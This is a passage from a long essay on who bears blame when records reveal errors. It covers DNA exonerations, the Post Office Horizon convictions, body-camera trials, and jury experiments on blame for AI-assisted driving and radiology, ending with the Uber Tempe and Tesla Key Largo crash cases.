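The odds of identifying the real offender were about half as high when a prosecutor's misconduct had contributed to the wrongful conviction. Weintraub and Bernstein suggest that prosecutors who have broken the rules may be more likely to oppose DNA testing afterwards, and that judges often follow a prosecutor's recommendation. This explanation is plausible, though the study can't prove it. The prosecutors with the most to lose from a test often had some influence over whether it took place.

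DNA databases have had a clearer effect on offenders. Jennifer Doleac's *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017) compared American offenders released shortly before and after their state began to collect DNA from people like them. Violent offenders whose profiles went into a database were 17 per cent less likely to be convicted of another crime within five years, and property offenders were 6 per cent less likely. A database also makes it easier to convict people who reoffend, so these figures may understate how much crime it deters.

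In a later study, Doleac and two colleagues examined a large expansion of Denmark's DNA database. Adding offenders to it reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent, and those who did reoffend were more likely to be identified.

Better tracing can therefore change behaviour. In both countries, though, the tool identified people who had chosen to commit a crime and could expect to be punished for it. A prosecutor who hides evidence has much less reason to expect punishment.

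### Who answered for the wrongful convictions

In *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, Gross, Possley and colleagues (2021; first published by the Registry in September 2020) examined the Registry's first 2,400 exonerations, including those that did not involve DNA. They found that official misconduct had contributed to 54 per cent of the false convictions. Police had committed misconduct in 35 per cent of the cases and prosecutors in 30 per cent. The most common kind, concealing evidence that favoured the defendant, occurred in 44 per cent.

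Officials were rarely disciplined, according to the report's figures as summarised in Reason's *Half of All False Convictions in the U.S. Involved Police or Prosecutor Misconduct*. They were disciplined in some form in 17 per cent of the cases with misconduct. For police the figure was 19 per cent, and at least 30 officers were convicted of crimes. For prosecutors it was 4 per cent, or roughly 29 cases out of 720. Two prosecutors lost their jobs, three lost their licences to practise law, and two were convicted of crimes.

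Ken Anderson of Texas was one of the few prosecutors to go to jail. In 1987 he won a murder conviction against Michael Morton, whose wife had been beaten to death at home. Morton spent almost 25 years in prison. In 2011 a DNA test on a bandana found near the house identified another man, Mark Norwood, whom a jury later convicted of the murder. Norwood had killed another woman in 1988, while Morton was in prison.

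The evidence of what Anderson had done came from old documents, as in the Boeing case, because the test on the bandana could not show it. The case files contained a transcript in which Morton's mother-in-law told investigators that the couple's three-year-old son had seen a "monster", not his father, attack his mother. Anderson, who had become a judge, gave up his law licence in 2013 and served five days of a ten-day jail sentence.

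In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the US Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue prosecutors for damages over how they present a case in court, even if the prosecutors acted maliciously. The Court accepted that this leaves a "genuinely wronged" defendant, as the official summary puts it, with no civil remedy against a dishonest prosecutor. It feared that the threat of lawsuits would make honest prosecutors timid. It also thought that judges might be less willing to free innocent people if doing so exposed prosecutors to damages.

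That second argument resembles the case for no-blame accident investigations. But Weintraub and Bernstein cite research finding that prosecutors, who already have immunity, still usually resist prisoners' claims of innocence. Prosecutors may be protecting their reputations, or may sincerely believe the prisoner is guilty. Boston University's *The Idiosyncrasies of Imbler* (2024) objects that absolute immunity protects deliberately dishonest prosecutors as well as honest ones.

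The Court assumed that supervisors and professional disciplinary boards would deter misconduct instead. The Center for Public Integrity (2003) reported that research since the ruling suggested they seldom did. UC Irvine's *Government misconduct cause of most wrongful convictions* reports that Gross thinks most of the necessary rules already exist and that enforcing them is the bigger problem.

In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Court made it harder to sue the prosecutor's office as well. In 1985 prosecutors in New Orleans charged John Thompson with murder and with a separate armed robbery. They had a laboratory report showing that the robber's blood was type B, but did not give it to the defence. Thompson's blood was type O. The robbery conviction discouraged him from testifying at the murder trial, and he was sentenced to death. A private investigator found the report in 1999, about a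 month before Thompson's scheduled execution. A second jury acquitted him of the murder in 2003.

Thompson had spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, and a jury ordered the district attorney's office to pay him $14 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award five to four, holding that one violation was not enough to show that the office had been deliberately indifferent to the need to train its staff. Louisiana courts had overturned four other convictions because the same office had withheld evidence, but the majority considered those cases too different because none involved a laboratory report or other physical evidence. Thompson had clear proof of who had held the report and what it would have shown, but he received nothing from that lawsuit.

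Compensation for exonerated people usually comes from taxpayers. Of the first 375 people whom DNA cleared, 268 received compensation. Some states pay a fixed sum for each year in prison, and cities settle lawsuits against their police. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied 44 large police departments and found that officers personally paid only 0.02 per cent of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. A city that has to pay several million dollars may supervise its police more carefully. But an officer who hid evidence has usually lost nothing, and may have retired decades earlier.

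### The Horizon accounts

In Britain, the Post Office's computer records led to wrongful convictions. The Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, self-employed people who often own the shop that houses the branch. From 1999 it moved their accounts onto Horizon, a system that the technology company Fujitsu built and maintained. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a subpostmaster had less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference.

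Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. At Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen froze while a branch was recording a cash delivery. Each time the user pressed "enter", Horizon recorded the delivery again, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. With paper accounts, a subpostmaster could have gone back through the slips and found the mistake, but Horizon showed a total without the underlying data needed to check it.

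At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall had to settle it or agree to repay it before the branch could keep trading normally. Some declared cash they didn't have, hoping the error would correct itself. The Post Office, which was also the alleged victim and the investigator, could then prosecute them for false accounting. Many people pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft.

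Hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015, as Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* recounts. The usual estimate is more than 900. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, put the number at about 1,000, including cases brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office. The inquiry also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

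A change in the law made these convictions easier. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical for complicated systems. Courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the system worked.

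The presumption seems fair if a defendant can find signs of a fault, as a driver might with a faulty speed camera. But the logs that could reveal a fault in Horizon belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data, but the trial went ahead without much of it. Weeks before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told her defence. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

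Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Some entries they inserted looked as though someone in the branch had made them. A user name in the log was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, but only someone who knew about the remote access could have explained why.

### How the faults came to light

In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to look into the subpostmasters' complaints. The firm's interim report in July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using that witness but did not tell the people he had helped to convict. It ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

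By 2013 the Post Office had an outside investigation and legal advice that its evidence was unsafe. Most of the proof became public only through a lawsuit. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led the 555 claimants, and a commercial funder paid for their case. The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's records of known errors, but the claimants' expert eventually gained access to them. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that its early version had not been "remotely robust".

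The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. After a television drama in January 2024 caused public outrage, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more at once. The law did not cover about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted separately with help from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of those cases were running late.

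The Post Office has also opposed appeals against convictions linked to Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. In June a group advising on the scandal told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that those convictions were unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

### Who has paid since

The 555 claimants settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million in 2019. After legal and funding costs, about £12 million remained, an average of roughly £22,000 each. The government later set up further compensation schemes, which had paid well over £1 billion to thousands of people by late 2025. People with quashed convictions can accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the claims process as slow and adversarial,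 mostly because of the Post Office's own approach. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked ministers to clear the remaining claims in the main shortfall scheme by the end of the year.

The government is the Post Office's only shareholder, so taxpayers bear most of this cost. Fujitsu acknowledged in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. In June 2026 the committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment.

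Police are investigating possible perjury and perversion of the course of justice. In 2025 they said they had identified seven suspects and that trials might not begin until 2028. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lost the honour she had received for her services to the company, but no executive or engineer appears to have been convicted. The government now tracks what it has done about the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, last updated in October (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

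In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers are reliable, but left it in force. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*, by a group of lawyers and computer scientists including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposes that a party relying on a computer record should first have to disclose the system's known bugs, its security standards and how its owner managed errors and changes. If these disclosures raised real doubts, that party would have to prove that the record was reliable.

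The main objection is that almost every trial now uses computer records, and a full inquiry into each phone or breathalyser would waste time. But a list of known bugs would often be easy to provide, because companies that maintain large systems usually keep one. Misra's lawyers could have used such a list to ask about the bug affecting 60 branches. The list would have been less useful for a fault that Fujitsu had not yet found, so defendants would sometimes still need the underlying data.

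### Testing, access and sanctions

| Record | Who took the blame before | Who bore a cost afterwards | Could they have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA tests, for the original crime | An innocent person | The real offender, in a minority of cases | Yes |
| DNA tests, for the wrongful conviction | Usually nobody | Mostly taxpayers, and occasionally an official | The official often could, but taxpayers could not |
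| Horizon accounts | Subpostmasters, who could check their own paper accounts | Subpostmasters, who could no longer check | Not when the software was at fault |
| Horizon error records | Subpostmasters | The Post Office, mostly with taxpayers' money | The Post Office could, by investigating and disclosing the bugs |

DNA cleared people because someone outside the prosecution could repeat the test. A laboratory can divide a sample and send part to another laboratory, which can interpret it without help from the police. Nobody could check the Post Office's Horizon system this way, because an outside expert needed Fujitsu's data and some knowledge of how its software worked. Most AI systems are more like Horizon in this respect.

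Access also depended on money and persistence. Every American state now has a law that lets at least some prisoners request DNA tests, and nonprofits often help them. The subpostmasters had no similar right to Horizon's error records, and individual defendants could rarely afford an expert. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, represented himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Evidence from Horizon's error records came out only when 555 people sued together. An applicant like Ana, with a single refused loan, would have even less reason to pay for an expert.

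Neither independent tests nor access to the records was enough to make the individuals responsible face consequences. American prosecutors had immunity, and *Connick* protected their offices from most claims over a single hidden report. The Post Office had no such immunity, which is one reason the subpostmasters could win. But fining it would mostly take money from the government that owns it, and subpostmasters who wanted to keep running a post office could not switch to a competitor. Boeing, by contrast, lost billions when regulators grounded its aircraft. Stronger deterrents would be prosecuting any Post Office managers who knowingly withheld evidence and making Fujitsu pay for part of the harm its software caused.

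## Controlled experiments on recordings, explanations and blame

An experiment can change the record and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a past case like the Post Office scandal. Researchers have run such experiments with police cameras, videos of police encounters, and written accounts of accidents involving AI, then measured how people behaved or whom they blamed.

### Cameras on half a police force

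In 2015 and 2016 the police department in Washington, DC gave body-worn cameras to about half of its patrol and station officers, chosen at random within each district. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) compared the 1,189 officers assigned a camera with the 1,035 assigned none. Both groups worked in the same department at the same time, under the same law and disciplinary rules, so the trial came close to testing what happens when an organisation adds a recording tool and changes nothing else.

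Officers assigned cameras did use them, uploading about 665 videos each per year, compared with 14 for the others. The best estimates were that cameras increased the use of force by 74 incidents a year per 1,000 officers and complaints by 57, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. For force, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more.

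Force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived, which suggests that the cameras didn't also improve the behavior of officers without them. That could have happened, since about a third of calls brought both kinds of officer. Yokum and colleagues also found no effect on the use of force at night, when fewer people are filming. That makes it less likely that bystanders' phones and street cameras were already having whatever effect a camera can have.

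Other trials have given more hopeful results. In a 2012 trial in Rialto, California, police use of force fell by about half and complaints by about 90 per cent. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies and estimated that cameras reduced complaints by 17 per cent. Complaints could have fallen because officers behaved better or just because people became less likely to complain. The estimate for force was a 7 per cent reduction, but the data were also compatible with an 8 per cent increase. Cameras seemed more likely to reduce force in departments that gave officers little choice about when to record.

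Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 studies of American police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Use of force fell by 11 per cent and complaints by 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant, and both figures combine the effects of cameras with those of training and other reforms.

A recording tool by itself therefore doesn't reliably change how people behave. If the same is true of companies, requiring Ana's bank to log more of its lending decisions might not lead it to restore the review it dropped.

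### What footage did to complaints

Body cameras may have more effect after someone complains. Chicago introduced them district by district between June 2016 and December 2017, so researchers could compare districts that had cameras with those still waiting for them. Çubukçu, Sahin and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, found that investigators closed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and disciplined more officers once cameras arrived. Officers became 64 per cent more likely to face discipline after an investigation, the researchers wrote in *The concrete effects of body cameras on police accountability* (Route Fifty, 2021).

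Before the cameras, investigators upheld 10 per cent of complaints from Black people and 21 per cent of those from White people. Afterwards, the racial gap in how often they closed complaints for lack of evidence faded. This looks like a real shift in accountability, because complaints that would once have ended with nobody held responsible now more often led to discipline for the officer, who could have acted differently.

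The Chicago study was not a randomised trial, and the city replaced its complaints agency during the same period. But that change applied to every district at once, so it can't easily explain a difference between districts with and without cameras.

The result is still hard to reconcile with the one from Washington, where Yokum and colleagues also counted upheld complaints and found no significant change. Their follow-up lasted only 212 days in each district, which may have been too short for many investigations to finish. Access to the footage could also matter. Chicago's complaints agency is independent of the police and can open the recordings itself. Çubukçu and colleagues note that police in New York withheld footage from the civilian complaints board in at least a couple of cases. The board upheld complaints twice as often when it had the footage, though footage may have been easier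 to get in some kinds of case than in others.

The increase in discipline may also be too small to deter anyone. If investigators upheld 10 of every 100 complaints before the cameras were introduced, a 64 per cent increase would raise that to about 16, and the other 84 would still end without discipline.

Many people wanted body cameras as a way to hold the police to account, but the cameras point away from the officer, so they also collect evidence used in cases against the people police arrest. The American Society of Criminology's *Evidence From Body-Worn Cameras Has Significant Effects On Prosecutorial Decision Making, Outcomes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 30,000 prosecutions in Baltimore, most of them for serious crimes. The availability of footage affected how often prosecutors dropped cases, how often defendants pleaded guilty, and the prison sentences that followed guilty pleas.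 Some of the strongest effects were in cases of crimes against police officers. The researchers knew whether footage existed, but not whether prosecutors had watched it.

### Where the camera points

Two accurate recordings of the same event can lead people to different conclusions. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments on this. In one, 203 adults who qualified for jury service in Illinois read a real police report, which described how an officer knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic and the startled driver accelerated and crashed. Some then watched 70 seconds of video from the officer's body camera, others watched the same 70 seconds from a dashboard camera, and the rest saw no video. All rated how intentionally the officer had acted and decided whether to bring charges.

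| What participants saw | Average rating of intent | Would charge with assault | Would charge with battery | Would charge with aggravated battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.1 | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Report and body camera | 3.1 | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.6 | 71% | 69% | 60% |

These differences can grow when a group decides by majority. Suppose a grand jury has 16 members who vote independently, and a charge needs at least nine votes. If each member has a 49 per cent chance of voting for an assault charge, the jury will bring it about 36 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 71 per cent, the jury will bring it about 93 per cent of the time. Real grand jurors talk to one another, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

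The body camera seems to make an act look less deliberate because it shows little of its wearer. In another experiment, 308 people watched someone do obviously deliberate things, such as tipping over a cup. Their average rating for intent was 6.4 when they watched from a few feet away and 5.0 when they watched through a body camera that didn't show the wearer's body. When the body camera showed the wearer's arms or feet, the rating rose to 6.5. Adding the wearer's name and photograph to the video did not have the same effect.

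Contrary to this explanation, people who read only the report were the most willing to bring charges, even though they thought the officer had acted least intentionally. Turner and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that people may have imagined something different from what the video showed.

*Look there!*, a separate study of recorded police encounters, also found that camera perspective affected how people judged an officer's actions. An earlier paper by Caruso and two other colleagues, cited by UCLA Anderson Review, showed that slow motion makes an act look more intentional. Viewers felt that the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed.

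Chat logs also present events from one viewpoint, showing what the user typed but not what the developer decided. If visibility affects readers of text as it affects viewers of video, a chat log would make the user's part in a harm look more deliberate than the developer's. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who was meant to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. In some versions they rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car.

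When only one driver had made a mistake, participants in the first study rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other. The gap was similar whether the driver at fault was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, participants in all five studies rated the human higher, but the gap varied greatly.

| Study | Participants | Format | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
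| 1 | 786 online | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

A human backup also reduced the machine's share, and so acted, to a small extent, as a moral crumple zone. A machine driver got an average rating of 68 when its backup was another machine, and 57 when it made the same mistake with a human as backup.

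Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient with carmakers and suggest that federal safety standards may be needed. The national sample only weakly supports this prediction, since the difference was just 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Information about who had made a mistake had a much larger effect, 64 points. So if an attribution tool could prove that only the car was at fault, most people would probably blame the car. The bias towards blaming the human matters when the tool shows that both were at fault, as is common in real accidents.

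### The warning a radiologist overruled

A record that AI gave a warning can also increase the blame on a human. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan and was being sued. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

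In every version of a case about bleeding in the brain, the radiologist missed the bleed. When the story didn't mention AI, 56 per cent of participants sided against the radiologist. The figure was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

This extra blame is partly reasonable, because a warning gives a doctor more reason to look again. How much more depends on how often the AI's warnings are false alarms. A careful radiologist will overrule most warnings if 90 of every 100 are false, but needs a very good reason to overrule one if only five are. Jurors need to know the false alarm rate to judge the decision, so a log that records only the warning is not enough.

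Telling participants about errors did change their judgements. Some learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it labels clear that contain an abnormality. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein says people also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI once they knew it wasn't perfect. Disclosing a medical AI's error rates would serve roughly the same purpose as a list of known bugs could have served for Horizon.

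The same team then varied whether the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI's warning. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct warning. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 75 per cent thought this fell short of the duty of care. That share was 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked once before the warning and again after it. The warning, the mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions.

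A hospital could adopt double reading to catch more bleeds or to look better in court, but the experiment can't show whether it catches more bleeds. As the medical news site AJMC (2026) notes, it is also unknown whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

Accepting AI advice can also protect a physician from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. If the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly soften their judgment.

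Doctors may respond by deferring to AI even when they think it is wrong, so a record can change their conduct without making anyone safer. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this could lead to more unnecessary scans and tests, making patients anxious and raising costs for everyone.

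Participants in the radiology experiments judged only the radiologist, so they could not blame the hospital for setting the workload or the developer for the AI's false alarms. The results show when people blame the radiologist more, but not whether they then blame anyone else less.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people detailed logs or a causal trace of an AI failure and asked them to divide the blame. Researchers could run one using a case like Ana's. One group would see only the loan officer's login record. Another would also see that the bank had dropped its review step, and a third would see a data attribution result that identified the mislabelled loan records. Each participant would divide 100 points of blame among the officer, the bank, the fine-tuner and the data supplier. If the second group gave the officer as many points as the first did, the fuller record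 would not have protected the officer.

### Choosing among true causes

Even with an accurate list of causes, people still have to decide which one matters most. In 1992 the psychologist Mark Alicke published an experiment about a driver called John, who was speeding home when he hit another car. Some participants read that John wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others read that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. The crash had other possible causes, such as oil on the road. People were more likely to name John as the main cause if he was hiding cocaine, although his reason for hurrying had no effect on how the cars collided.

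Alicke thinks people first want to blame someone and then interpret the evidence to justify it. They may exaggerate how much control the person had, or demand less proof than usual. Other psychologists think people don't need to want to blame anyone for this to happen. People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal or broke a rule as the cause, and hiding cocaine breaks a more serious rule than hiding a present. Both explanations predict that people will blame someone more after learning an unflattering but irrelevant fact about them.

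After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues report that investigators found no evidence of this. Detailed logs could reveal many facts of this kind that are true. If the bank's records showed that Ana's loan officer had been shopping online that morning, people might blame the officer more, even if the officer had spent the same four seconds on every file that day.

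Turner and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors' existing attitudes towards the police affected how they interpreted an officer's actions, whether or not they had seen the body camera footage.

Alicke's result is compatible with the 64-point effect in the car experiments, where people mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake. Only one driver in those stories had done anything wrong, so people had little choice about whom to blame, whereas John's crash had several plausible causes. Most AI harms are more like John's crash. If a tool found five but-for causes of Ana's refusal, people could pick whichever one justified blaming someone they already disliked. Tracing should limit motivated blame most when it can rule someone out completely.

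### From imaginary cases to real ones

The percentages in these experiments are poor forecasts of what courts will do. In the Illinois experiment, between half and four-fifths of participants would have charged the officer, depending on the charge and what they saw. But between 2005 and 2011, only 41 American officers were charged with murder or manslaughter over on-duty shootings, while police reported about 2,700 justified homicides to the FBI. Shootings are very different from a knock on a car window, but the contrast shows that real charging decisions can differ widely from the answers people give in a study.

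Participants also decide alone, after a few minutes of reading. Real jurors hear from both sides' experts, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. These differences might correct a bias or strengthen it. Awad and colleagues point out that people's answers about hypothetical and real situations differ mostly when the question is how they themselves would act. Their judgements of other people may be more realistic. Even so, given the drop from 17 points to fewer than 3 in the car studies, the direction of such results seems more reliable than their size.

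Experiments can matter even for malpractice claims that settle, as most do, because lawyers negotiate partly on what they expect a jury to do. If a hospital's lawyers believe that a logged AI warning raises the chance of losing from 56 to 75 per cent, the expected cost of a claim worth $1 million at trial rises from $560,000 to $750,000, before legal fees. A hospital that employs the radiologist would usually have to pay that money, so even blaming only the doctor could give the hospital a reason to change the workload and the choice of AI, both of which it controls.

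## Court cases over harms by automated systems

Lawyers have few decided cases about automated systems to help them predict what a jury will do. Two of the best documented involve cars whose data let investigators follow a fatal crash almost second by second. Prosecutors in Arizona charged only the person at the wheel, while a jury in Florida ordered the carmaker to pay $243 million. Some other claimants have won with little more than a screenshot as evidence, and others are still trying to find out whether an algorithm decided their case.

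### What a car records and who can read it

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, usually inside the airbag computer. In a crash it typically saves the last five seconds of measurements such as speed and braking, and whether the driver wore a seat belt. Carmakers don't have to fit one, but those that do must make sure a tool for reading it is on sale. A 2015 federal law says the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, so investigators normally need that person's consent or a court order.

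This recorder can prove that a car was travelling at 62 mph and nobody was braking, but not whether a driver-assistance system had detected the person ahead. Cars with such systems store that evidence separately, often in the manufacturer's own format. When a Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018, federal investigators could not read its data without the company's help (Fortune, 2018).

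A crashed Tesla sends some of its data to the company's servers. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who says that a small memory card behind the dashboard holds more, sometimes going back to the day the owner bought the car. The data on the card is difficult to extract, and the card may be lost before anyone tries, because insurers often write off wrecked cars and sell them for parts. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who handles such cases, advises owners to ask their insurer to keep the car until someone has worked out what happened.

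### Uber's test car in Tempe

Elish discussed the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber held the car's data and gave investigators a full set. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB used the data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road.

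| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

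IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the car's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous locations and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

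The car was 243 feet from her at 3.9 seconds before impact. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake, the car needed only about 140 feet to stop, so it could have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly. It didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it no longer had room to stop.

Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The driver was supposed to take over, but got no alert when that second began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

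A camera inside the car showed that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The phone was out of the camera's view, but police determined that she had been watching the television show *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

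Video from another camera could have misled people in the driver's favour, because it shows Herzberg emerging from the dark only two seconds before the crash. When investigators went to the road at the same time of night, they could see much further than the video showed. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It called her long distraction a typical effect of this complacency. KQED reported Uber's position that the driver, not the system, was supposed to intervene. But if people tend to stop watching, a company that relies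 on one person to watch should expect that person to fail sometimes.

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, prosecutors announced that they had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (quoted in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

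More detailed logs might not have changed this. To convict a company, prosecutors generally have to prove that people in charge knew about a serious risk and disregarded it, or came close to doing so. Just Security compares the decision with an Indiana case in which prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over three deaths in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known about the flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. The Tempe log showed that the software had discarded Herzberg's history, but not who at Uber had understood the danger.

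Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. It later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to let the car brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a crash was unavoidable. The reconstruction therefore helped identify faults that Uber repaired, but the driver was the only person a court held responsible. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, though Uber had more ways to prevent it.

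### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

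Moments later the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data showing what its cameras and software had detected. The car's own copy was then marked for deletion, as usual. When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla searched its servers and said it had never received the complete package.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart, then opened a copy of the data. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

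The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favour without a trial on whether the car was defective. She refused, finding too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). She did find Tesla negligent in failing to locate the data, and ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs' reasonable costs of recovering and analysing them. At the trial that summer, the jury heard testimony from a Tesla software engineer that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its copy of the data.

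Jurors also watched a video made from the snapshot, which showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs had said before the trial that separate radar data would show the car detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away.

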